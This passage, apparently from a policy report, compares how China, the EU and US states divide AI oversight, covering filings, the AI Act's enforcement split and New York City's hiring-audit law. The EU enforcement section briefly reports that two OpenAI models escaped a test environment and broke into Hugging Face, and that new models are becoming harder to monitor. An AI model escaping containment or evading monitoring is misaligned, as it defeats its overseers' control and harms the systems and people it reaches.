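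The review is also strongest when a service first enters the market. After an important update, the standard leaves the company to repeat the assessment itself. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the filing of only one service out of more than a thousand, while developers were constantly updating their models. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete so hard and release new versions so fast.

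### Registration

Suppose a second company builds a revision app for schoolchildren that calls the Chengdu model through its programming interface. The model has already passed, so the app needs only registration, the lighter procedure. The provincial cyberspace office registers the app and issues a number for it to display. The CAC does not review the app individually.

This split is close to the one that suited the hiring software in the first section's invented figures. Its weakness is that risk can come from how a model is used. A model that passed review as a general chatbot may do harm as a counsellor for distressed teenagers, and the provincial office may be the only authority that looks at the app before launch. The CAC has pulled one such use, services that imitate human company, back into full review. The September and October filings included one of these services, and Merits &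 Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that special national rules for them took effect in July.

Registration has grown much faster than filing. The CAC publishes new totals every two months. The figures below come from its announcement, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 2026 reports by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation (January–February and March–April), and the financial news outlet Yicai (May–June and July–August).

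| Period | New filings (CAC decides) | New registrations (province decides) |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total at 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Provinces have made more of the decisions than the CAC since the summer of 2026, although each one concerns a smaller matter. The totals may cover only part of the market. Only 1,586 services had completed either procedure by the end of June, yet Merits & Tree reports that the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses in AI applications. Some of the 14,000 may have been filed products that broke the rules, or tools too minor to need a number, but these cannot account for all of them.

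### How much provinces differ

Filing and registration are concentrated in a few places. Each provincial office announces its running totals on its own dates. The table draws on 2026 reports in Beijing Daily, Yicai and Eastmoney for filings, and in Jiemian, National Business Daily and Yicai for registrations.

| | Filed | Registered | Registrations per filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 325 (28 October) | 352 (19 November) | 1.1 |
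| Guangdong | 230 (11 November) | 108 (20 October) | 0.5 |
| Shanghai | 213 (11 November) | 278 (26 November) | 1.3 |
| Whole country | 1,245 (31 October) | 955 (31 October) | 0.8 |

The three leaders account for about 62 per cent of filings, and the other 28 provincial-level authorities on the mainland share the rest. Beijing's lead is shrinking. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) put the city's share at 30 per cent in January 2026, and by late October it was about 26 per cent. These comparisons depend on the date because the counts rise in jumps. Yicai reported that Guangdong announced 36 filings in one batch on 24 November, which raised its total by 16 per cent in under two weeks.

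Guangdong's low number of registrations is the most interesting figure, since provinces control registration. Guangdong is home to Tencent, Huawei and several phone makers, so its companies may be more likely to train their own models than to build on somebody else's. Its cyberspace office may also be slower or stricter than Shanghai's. The total rose from 47 in April to 108 in October, which suggests that the office, or demand, was catching up. The announcements list only the registered services, not the number of applications and refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether the office is strict or has few applicants.

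Beijing officials said at a February 2026 press conference that one-to-one guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is the city's own figure, and no comparable one exists for other provinces. If it is right, filing is now easier for Beijing applicants than it was for the Hangzhou company two years earlier, though filing may have become faster across the whole country since then.

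Local governments have strong reasons to help. According to Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026), Beijing's mayor cited the city's lead in registered models as an achievement in the annual government work report. Shanghai's economy and information commission offers AI companies vouchers for computing power, use of other firms' models and training data (2026). The vouchers for using other firms' models support the kind of product that needs only registration, so they may partly explain why Shanghai has so many of these products. Some city and district governments also pay cash awards to companies whose models complete the national filing.

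A local government that gives awards for passing review has a conflict of interest, because the provincial office that reviews a model belongs to the same political hierarchy that wants it approved. The CAC's second review is a check on leniency in filings, but registrations have no such check before launch. An office that approves a poor app also bears little of the harm if most of the users live elsewhere. This doesn't prove that any office has lowered its standards, but it does make a rising number of filings and registrations poor evidence of good oversight.

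### Shenzhen and Shanghai write their own rules

Provinces and some cities can also pass AI regulations. Shenzhen and Shanghai both did so in 2022, before China had any national rules for generative AI. Shenzhen's regulation calls for assessing high-risk AI in advance, and for disclosure and later follow-up for the rest. It also lets companies try out low-risk products that China has no standards for yet, if the products meet advanced international standards. Shanghai keeps a list of high-risk products that need a compliance review. It also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, and for a list of minor violations that officials will not punish.

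Both cities described these regulations as measures to promote the AI industry, and most of the provisions concern data, computing power, talent and funding. Hangzhou and Xiamen published similar drafts in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree. Cities use such laws to compete for AI companies, but a Shenzhen company still needs the CAC's approval for a new public chatbot. Shenzhen has more freedom to legislate than most cities because, as a special economic zone, it may adapt national law in its regulations. The national legislature granted this power and could withdraw it.

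The two regulations show how provinces can test policies in a centralised country. Both sorted AI by risk before the national government did. The national government's 2023 measures also call for supervision by category and grade, but they do not define the grades. Shenzhen and Shanghai had the chance to learn how a list of high-risk products works in practice, and Beijing can copy the list or ignore it without losing anything.

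### What the division sorts by

Which authorities handle a Chinese AI service depends on whether it can influence public opinion and whether the model behind it is new to officials. A company that trains a modest chatbot to write poems for the public needs the full review at both the provincial and national levels, while a company that uses a far more capable model only in its own laboratory needs neither filing nor registration, even if the model could help design a pathogen.

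Beijing treats political speech as the kind of cross-border harm, or spillover, that matters in Oates's test. A chatbot built in Chengdu answers users in every province, and the national leadership regards one careless answer about the Party's history as a national matter. Local tastes count for little, because the leadership does not want provinces to differ on what a chatbot may say about the Party. On those premises, a single standard and a single final decision make sense. But the premises are political, so these cases go to Beijing for different reasons than a case involving a pathogen would.

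Novelty is a useful test more generally. An official can easily check whether a model already has a filing number. The test also adapts without changes to the law, because each new model goes to the CAC regardless of how much compute went into it. But the test applies only to services. The measures regulate whoever offers a model to the public, which doesn't clearly include a developer that only publishes the weights for others to download.

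### Frontier risks and the centre's reserved powers

Provincial offices have no assigned role in catastrophic risks from frontier models, and none of the 31 risks in the filing standard is a dangerous capability. Some questions about weapons would fall under content the law prohibits, but the test checks whether the chatbot gives a forbidden answer to an ordinary user. It does not measure how much the model could help a determined expert, or whether the model would act against its operators' instructions.

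National bodies deal with such risks, so far mainly through guidance and research. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, lists loss of human control and help with nuclear and biological weapons among the dangers of AI, but it does not require companies to submit models for testing. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and institutes set up in 2025, represents the country in exchanges with foreign AI safety institutes but cannot give orders to developers. The *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026), published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, acknowledges that testing is getting harder and that traditional management is struggling to adapt. The national planning agency said in July 2026 that it was speeding up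 work on a general AI law, as Merits & Tree also reports. Such a law could make a particular regulator responsible for frontier models for the first time.

The central government has kept several other powers. The CAC can have other agencies block a foreign AI service that breaks the 2023 measures. Only national bodies can write the filing standard or add new types of service to the filing system, as the CAC did with models that run on phones.

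National bodies also decide which technology may leave the country. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict companies' deployment of listed models abroad, but would not stop foreigners from using a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Until the final list takes effect, companies must file a record before exporting the listed technologies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

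The draft comes closer than the filing system to sorting AI by capability, but it mostly aims to keep valuable technology in China and, according to the ministry, to prevent misuse. It would not protect people in China from a dangerous model, and a developer could still release one openly. Provinces may help run it. Under China's older list of restricted technologies, exporters apply to the provincial commerce department, and in 2020 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, applied to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau.

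### Central command or provincial discretion?

Provinces in this system can be read as the CAC's branch offices. The CAC approves each new model itself, the same standard applies everywhere, and no province can exempt a company from filing or authorise a model that the CAC has refused. Provinces also lack the protection against losing their role that US Agreement States have, since the CAC could end provincial registration by announcing a new procedure.

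The other reading emphasizes that provinces employ the officials. Provincial cyberspace offices take professional direction from the CAC but answer to the provincial Party committee, which controls their budgets and appointments. *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (Xu 2011) describes this as the general pattern of Chinese government, in which the centre controls the careers of provincial leaders while provinces run most of the economy and compete with one another. AI oversight fits this pattern well. Provinces choose how many staff to assign, how much to help applicants, when a file is ready to send to the CAC and whether to reward successful applicants. They also interpret the vague criteria that trigger the procedure, so an office that reads "social mobilization" narrowly can spare a local company the procedure unless the CAC notices.

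The evidence supports the first reading for filing and, within limits, the second for registration. In filing, provinces affect how long a company waits and how well it prepares, but a province gains little by being lenient if the CAC then rejects the model. Outsiders cannot tell how much the CAC's second review matters unless it publishes how often it rejects cases that provinces have sent up. If it almost never rejects them, the provinces are deciding in practice. Registration explicitly gives provinces the decision, and the differences between Guangdong and Shanghai are consistent with their offices using that power differently. But provinces can use it only for products that run on models the CAC has already approved.

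## How does the European Union divide the work between member states and the Commission?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, separates oversight of AI products from oversight of the models inside them. An AI system is a finished product with a purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants, and national authorities oversee most of these. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can go into thousands of different products. Only the European Commission enforces the rules on these models, through a department called the AI Office. China makes a similar distinction between new models and apps built on approved ones. But companies in the EU don't need official approval to release a general-purpose model, so most oversight happens after release.

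### The two tracks

| Type of AI | Example | Who enforces | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Scoring citizens on their behaviour | National authorities* | February 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, exams, credit scoring | National authorities* | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk parts of regulated products | Software in a medical device | National product regulators | 2 August 2028 |
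| AI that people should recognise as AI | Chatbots, deepfakes | National authorities* | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The model behind a chatbot | AI Office | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |

The AI Office takes over from national authorities if the system is part of a very large online platform or, with some exceptions, if one company built both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on.

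High-risk systems are legal, but their developers have to check the training data for bias, keep records, and design the systems so that a person can oversee them. Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties. They have to write technical documentation, tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

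The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends, and can then argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also put a smaller model in this category, for example because very many businesses rely on it. It can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object, so the threshold is easier to update than one that only a legislature can change. The AI Office also has authority over smaller general-purpose models and can ask about one that worries it, although their developers don't have to report to it routinely.

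### What national authorities do

*Article 70*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products on the market and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. Each state must also name a notifying authority, which approves the private firms that certify some high-risk systems. These authorities must be independent and have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Member states had to name them by 2 August 2025.

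A member state cannot easily put all of this oversight in one office, because *Article 74*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, assigns many cases to regulators that already know the field. The authority that checks medical devices also checks the AI in them. Financial supervisors oversee high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services. For police, border and court systems, the state must choose its data-protection authority or an equally independent body. States may depart from the first two rules if they make sure the regulators coordinate.

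These authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and its training data. They can get the source code only if other evidence has proved insufficient and they need the code to judge whether the system complies. Several authorities can investigate a system together, with the AI Office coordinating.

*Article 81*, also in the Commission's text, covers disagreements between national authorities. Suppose the Dutch authority finds that exam-marking software gives dyslexic pupils unfairly low marks. The developer doesn't fix it, so the authority orders it off the Dutch market and notifies the Commission and the other member states on 1 March. The Polish authority, whose schools use the same software, disagrees with the order and has until 1 June to object. The Commission then consults both sides and has until 1 September to decide. If it agrees with the Dutch, all member states must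 take similar action against the software. If it agrees with the Poles, the Dutch must lift their order. If nobody objects, the order counts as justified. For banned uses, the limits are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision.

One strict authority can get a bad product removed from the whole EU market. But the procedure begins only when some authority acts, and if a lax authority never investigates, the others have no decision to object to. EU medicines law had the same weakness in the case of the drug Mediator. The Commission can sue a member state that neglects its duties, but this usually takes years. The Commission also has no general power to take over a case, as the European Central Bank can take over the supervision of a small bank.

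### What only the Commission does

*Article 88* of the AI Act (activeMind.legal edition) gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The legislators wanted to make the best use of expertise pooled at EU level (*Recital 162*). The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, and order the developer to reduce a risk. If that isn't enough, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

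National authorities can ask the Commission to use these powers or to help with their own cases. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because the model's developer won't share information, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to pass on whatever information it considers relevant.

The division between systems and models is less clear for products such as ChatGPT, where the same company trained the model and sells the system. Article 75 covers these products, and EU legislators rewrote it in 2026.

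### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed a package of amendments in November 2025. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on high-risk uses would have begun.

The original Article 75, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* preserves, let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. The Omnibus makes that power exclusive and extends it in two ways. It now covers companies in the same corporate group, so a developer can't avoid supervision by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another. It also covers any AI system that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the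 EU). Grok, the chatbot in the social network X, qualifies on both grounds.

Under exceptions to the first ground, national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure such as power grids, and the administration of justice, as well as systems that police forces, border authorities and banks develop themselves. They also supervise most deployers. If a school uses a chatbot to mark exams, the AI Office supervises the chatbot's developer and the national authority supervises the school.

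The AI Office gained the powers of an ordinary market surveillance authority, and some new ones, over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms, with help from the national police if the company resists. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not ask whether it is necessary. The AI Office can charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

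In return, national authorities got procedural rights. The AI Office must notify them before it takes a system off their market, though it does not need their consent. A national authority with good reason to suspect one of these systems can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then only has to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. It has four months to answer, by which time the company may already have replaced the product.

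The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules, by 16 months for uses such as hiring and credit scoring and by 12 months for regulated products. Legislators said this was mainly because both the technical standards that tell developers how to comply and the national authorities were late. The slower states therefore delayed protection even for people in countries that had prepared on time.

The delay can last longer for existing products. A system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a company could launch one in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. Developers update most AI software often, which limits the effect, but the exemption gives them a reason to call their updates minor.

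### Which countries were ready

Most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of their plans. Ireland announced its main choices on 16 September 2025, six weeks late, but was still among the first six countries to do so (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that only eight of the 27 member states had a contact point on the Commission's list by March 2026.

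The next table combines the April 2026 version of the list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* with later news from Germany.

| Member state | Contact point | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Communications commissioner | Listed |
| Ireland | Minister for enterprise | Listed |
| Italy | National cybersecurity agency | Listed |
| Latvia | Consumer protection centre | Listed |
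| Lithuania | Communications regulator | Listed |
| Luxembourg | Data-protection commission | Listed, final decision pending |
| Slovenia | Communications agency | Listed, final decision pending |
| Spain | AI supervision agency | Listed, final decision pending |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Blank in April, in place since July 2026 |
| France and 17 others | – | Blank in April |

The list probably overstates the delays somewhat. Denmark's entry was blank, although a Danish law naming its authorities had taken effect on the day of the deadline. Still, several of the largest countries clearly missed the deadline by many months.

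The eight listed contact points come from six kinds of institution. A cybersecurity agency will probably look for different problems in a hiring tool than a data-protection commission would. The authorities might learn from these differences if they compare results. Ireland's choice of a minister is unusual because Article 70 requires independent authorities, although a contact point doesn't have to run the investigations.

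### Spain's agency and Germany's

Spain created a dedicated AI supervision agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the AI Act existed, and based it in A Coruña. A single agency lets a small number of specialists work on every kind of AI system in one place, but a draft Spanish law of 2025 would give oversight of biometric and border systems to the data-protection authority, credit scoring to the Bank of Spain, and AI used in courts to the body that governs judges. Despite this early start, Spain's designation was still pending in April 2026.

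Germany gave AI supervision to an existing regulator, the Federal Network Agency. The agency already oversees electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways, so it has experience inspecting large companies and defending its decisions in court. The Bundestag passed the implementing law in June 2026, when ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) described the agency as the central contact point and supervisor for AI. The agency took on the role at the end of July, almost a year after the EU deadline, according to its press release, *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026). Financial and product regulators remain responsible for their own sectors.

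The German plan also reopened the question of whether federal or state authorities should oversee AI. Germany's 16 states, called Länder, carry out federal laws unless the constitution provides otherwise. They run most of the police, the schools and much of the public administration, all of which may use high-risk AI. In 2025, data-protection commissioners from the Länder objected to a federal agency checking the AI of state authorities, and argued that Article 74 made them responsible for overseeing AI systems used in policing and justice. In its draft, the federal government responded by proposing an independent chamber inside the Federal Network Agency for these sensitive cases.

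Germany's state governments, the Länder, sit in the upper chamber, the Bundesrat, which cleared the law in July 2026. *KI-MIG*, a statement by TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed the pooling of supervision and called for capable authorities to be built up quickly. The association's members may earn money certifying AI, so they have an interest in a single, predictable regulator. Still, the Länder would have struggled to staff 16 separate AI offices. The commissioners' objection is strongest for police systems, where independence matters more than technical skill.

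### One credit-scoring tool, several authorities

A German bank with €60 billion in assets buys a credit-scoring tool from a software company in Munich. The tool runs on a general-purpose model that a US company trained with more than 10^25 operations. Journalists find that the tool gives lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names. In the same month, security researchers show that the model can guide an amateur through an attack on payment systems.

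| Problem | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The tool discriminates | BaFin, Germany's financial regulator | Demand documents and data, order a correction, take the tool off the German market |
| The bank ignored warnings about it | BaFin | Order changes, impose a fine |
| Austrian banks use the same tool | Austria's financial regulator | The same in Austria; the Commission decides if the two regulators disagree |
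| Applicants want to challenge decisions | Data-protection authorities, courts | Order a review, award compensation |
| The model helps attackers | AI Office | Test the model, order safeguards, restrict or withdraw it, impose a fine |

The bank is large enough for the European Central Bank to supervise it directly, but BaFin still oversees its AI. Under Article 74, BaFin should tell the ECB without delay about anything that could affect the bank's financial soundness. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can get the relevant documents through BaFin.

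The division depends on who builds the tool. If the bank builds it on the US model, the bank is both developer and deployer, and BaFin supervises both roles. If the US company sells a finished scoring tool, the AI Office supervises that company and BaFin supervises only the bank. The Omnibus exception for finance doesn't apply in the second case, because it covers only systems that financial institutions provide. Applicants would suffer the same discrimination in both cases, but a different regulator would supervise the developer.

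The bias in the Munich tool may come from the US developer's model, not from anything the Munich company added. BaFin can make the company filter the results or make the bank stop using the tool, but it cannot order the developer to retrain the model. The AI Office could, if the developer had broken its own duties, but a bias in one country's loan decisions may not amount to a systemic risk. BaFin's correction might then work in Germany while products in other sectors keep using the same flawed model.

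If the AI Office withdraws the model, the scoring tool stops working. The Office's duty to notify national authorities in advance covers AI systems but not the models they are built on, so BaFin might get little warning. Since 2025, EU rules have required banks to plan for the loss of a critical IT supplier, which should limit the disruption.

The AI Office can act against the model today, but the high-risk duties on the scoring tool start only in December 2027, and later still if the tool is already on sale and its design stays the same. Until then, applicants depend on older law. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under data-protection law when lenders rely on it heavily. The ruling helps individuals contest their scores but doesn't oblige the developer to look for bias before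 selling the tool.

### The Commission's first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Regulation Enters a Stage of "Substantive Enforcement"* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Benifei called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Commission also opened channels for public complaints, for companies that build on a model, and for whistleblowers.

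The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an analysis by the lawyer Mätzler, warns that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information". On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with actual incidents.

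By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions covered the number of incidents, the effects in the EU, what the companies had changed, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for EU capacity to verify those claims.

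The publicly known enforcement has consisted of questions. The AI Office has had its powers for less than four months, so this is a reasonable first step, and it has asked the right questions. But no national authority could have asked them with the same legal force, so if the AI Office accepts poor answers, nobody else in the EU can take over. Article 88 has the same weakness as federal ceilings in American law.

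### Should more of the work move to Brussels?

The best argument for centralising further is that 27 authorities may each have to learn how the same hiring tool works. The Omnibus centralises some of the work. When a high-risk system needs outside certification and falls under the AI Office, the Commission now arranges one assessment for the whole EU, which approved private firms carry out.

Supporters of a larger central role can also point to the missed deadlines, and to how hard it is to tell whether a fault lies in a product or in the model it uses. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the cause may be the model, the software around it, or both. An investigator who can examine only the product may never find out which. The legislators gave coherence as one reason for having the AI Office oversee both the model and the product when the same developer makes them.

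Member states have the strongest case for keeping oversight where they already have experienced supervisors. The Commission's 2025 proposal exempted only AI in regulated products from the AI Office's exclusive authority. The final text also exempted banks, police, borders, critical infrastructure and courts, where national governments most wanted to keep control. The argument for banks is practical. As the Act's Recital 158 explains, financial supervisors can add AI checks to their existing procedures, whereas an official in Brussels would first have to learn about the bank. For police and courts, the argument is more about self-government. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and many citizens would object to Commission officials inspecting their police, even if the officials did it well.

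Another objection is that the AI Office lacks the independence that member states have to give national authorities. It is part of the Commission, a political body that also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates with Washington. Uuk's newsletter reports a renewed Commission push for a global AI agreement that would need American support. The Commission might hesitate to withdraw an American company's model during such talks. There is no evidence that it has done so, and a small country would probably be easier to pressure than the Commission, but the concern grows as more tasks move to the Commission.

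Member states caused only some of the delays. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and the European standards bodies were also late. A fully central system would have had these problems too.

Testing systems centrally and handling complaints locally, the split that suited the hiring software in the first section, would avoid much of the duplication. A national authority that does nothing is a harder problem. Centralising oversight of all high-risk systems would be an expensive solution. The EU could instead give the AI Office a power like the ECB's to take over a case from a national authority.

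## How well do US states and cities oversee everyday uses of AI?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so much of the law written specifically for everyday uses of AI comes from states and cities. In 2025, 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Trackers disagree on the total number of laws in force, partly because they differ on whether to count measures that only set up a study group or restrict the state's own agencies. According to *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report by New York City's Public Advocate, an elected watchdog, enacted AI legislation around the country remains limited in number and reach. A few states also regulate frontier models, but most state laws concern what people do with AI.

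### Where state and city powers already reach

| Area | Example in force | What it does | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | New York City's Local Law 144 (2023) | Requires a yearly bias audit and notice to candidates | City consumer and worker department |
| Insurance | Colorado's law on insurers' algorithms (2021) | Bars insurers from using data or algorithms that discriminate unfairly | Insurance commissioner |
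| Health care | California's SB 1120 (2025) | Stops health insurers from letting software alone refuse care as unnecessary | Health insurance regulators |
| Companion chatbots | California's SB 243 (2026) | Requires a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts | Injured users, in court |
| Sexual imagery | Texas's deepfake offence (2023) | Makes it a crime to produce or share sexual deepfakes without consent | Prosecutors |
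| Elections | Washington State's synthetic media law (2023) | Requires a label on deepfakes of candidates | Candidates, in court |
| Self-driving cars | California's permit rules | Require a permit to test or operate driverless cars | Department of Motor Vehicles |

Most of these laws give AI cases to institutions that already dealt with the same kind of harm. Colorado's insurance commissioner could examine insurers long before they used machine learning, and Texas prosecutors already handled sexual offences. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) found the work harder at first because it had to judge statistical audits.

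Cities can also act without an AI-specific law. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that turn ordinary photos into fake nude images. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator had paid $100,000 to settle. New sites are easy to open, so the suit probably reduced the supply without ending it. Since May 2026, federal law has required platforms to take down such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

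States have had less success overseeing AI in elections. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it restricted free speech and the other because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post. In New Hampshire, thousands of voters received calls just before the January 2024 primary in which a fake voice of President Biden urged them not to vote. The state prosecuted the consultant behind the calls, Steve Kramer, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone calls, had already fined him $6 million.

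### Where federal coverage is thin

State oversight is most important where the federal government has done least. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares 684 federal documents about AI, dated January 2020 to January 2026, with ratings by 272 experts. The experts rated each sector's vulnerability to 24 kinds of AI risk from 1 to 5. A language model classified the documents by sector, by risk, and by whether they described specific measures or only mentioned the sector in passing.

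| Sector | Documents mentioning it | Share of all 684 | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61% | 282 |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 269 |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 67 |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 36 |
| Real estate and rental | 48 | 7% | 8 |

Experts typically gave finance and insurance the highest vulnerability score for 17 of the 24 risks, but few federal documents discuss the sector. To measure the mismatch, the study converts the score v to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts s, the share of documents on a given risk that mention the sector:

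gap = (v − 1)/4 − s

For fraud and scams, finance has a score of 5, and 20 per cent of the federal documents on that risk mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The gap would disappear only if every federal document on fraud mentioned finance, which nobody expects, so it is useful only for ranking sectors. When the measure also counts how detailed the documents are, finance and health care have the widest gaps.

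These gaps do not show that banks and hospitals use AI without supervision. The study counts proposals alongside enacted laws, and it leaves out state law and most general law. A bank that refuses a loan because of the applicant's race breaks federal law whether a clerk or a program made the decision. Insurance looks as if few rules cover it partly because Congress left most of its regulation to the states in 1945. States also license doctors. Because states are already the main regulators in these fields, a weak state regulator leaves a larger gap there than it would in national security.

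### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software to screen candidates for a job or promotion to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. Suppose the software passes 100 of 400 men (25 per cent) and 54 of 300 women (18 per cent). The ratio for women is 18/25 = 0.72. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish this ratio but not to change the software.

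The law also leaves a lot to the employer's judgement. It covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Two employers using the same product can have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers soon after the law took effect. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Each document turned up for under 5 per cent of employers, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. Some used no such software, some had decided that the law didn't apply to theirs, and some may have sent notices by email. Outsiders cannot tell these employers from lawbreakers, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

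Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may be that fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. A discrimination suit based on a published audit could cost an employer much more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year. A later search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 audit reports published by November 2024, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500.

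### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

New York City reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. If all 17 were real, the city caught about one violation in 17. But the state auditors called them only potential violations, and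 the city declined to fully investigate all of them, so the share it missed is unknown.

The sample also makes the city's record look better than it probably was. All 32 companies had published an audit, so they were making some effort to comply. The comparison leaves out employers that used covered software but published no audit.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but when the state's auditors called its 311 hotline to report hiring software, operators misrouted 75 per cent of the calls. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Rejected applicants are also unlikely to complain about software that the employer never disclosed, and even those who know about it cannot see how it scored other applicants.

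The DCWP also had an arrangement with the city's technology office for evaluating software, but did not consult it when judging possible violations. The state's auditors concluded that the department could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did, whereas the students' study had described the law as giving it no such power.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to study why so few people complained. It said that its resources were limited and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak reason, since the department had looked at few employers and missed most of what the state's auditors found.

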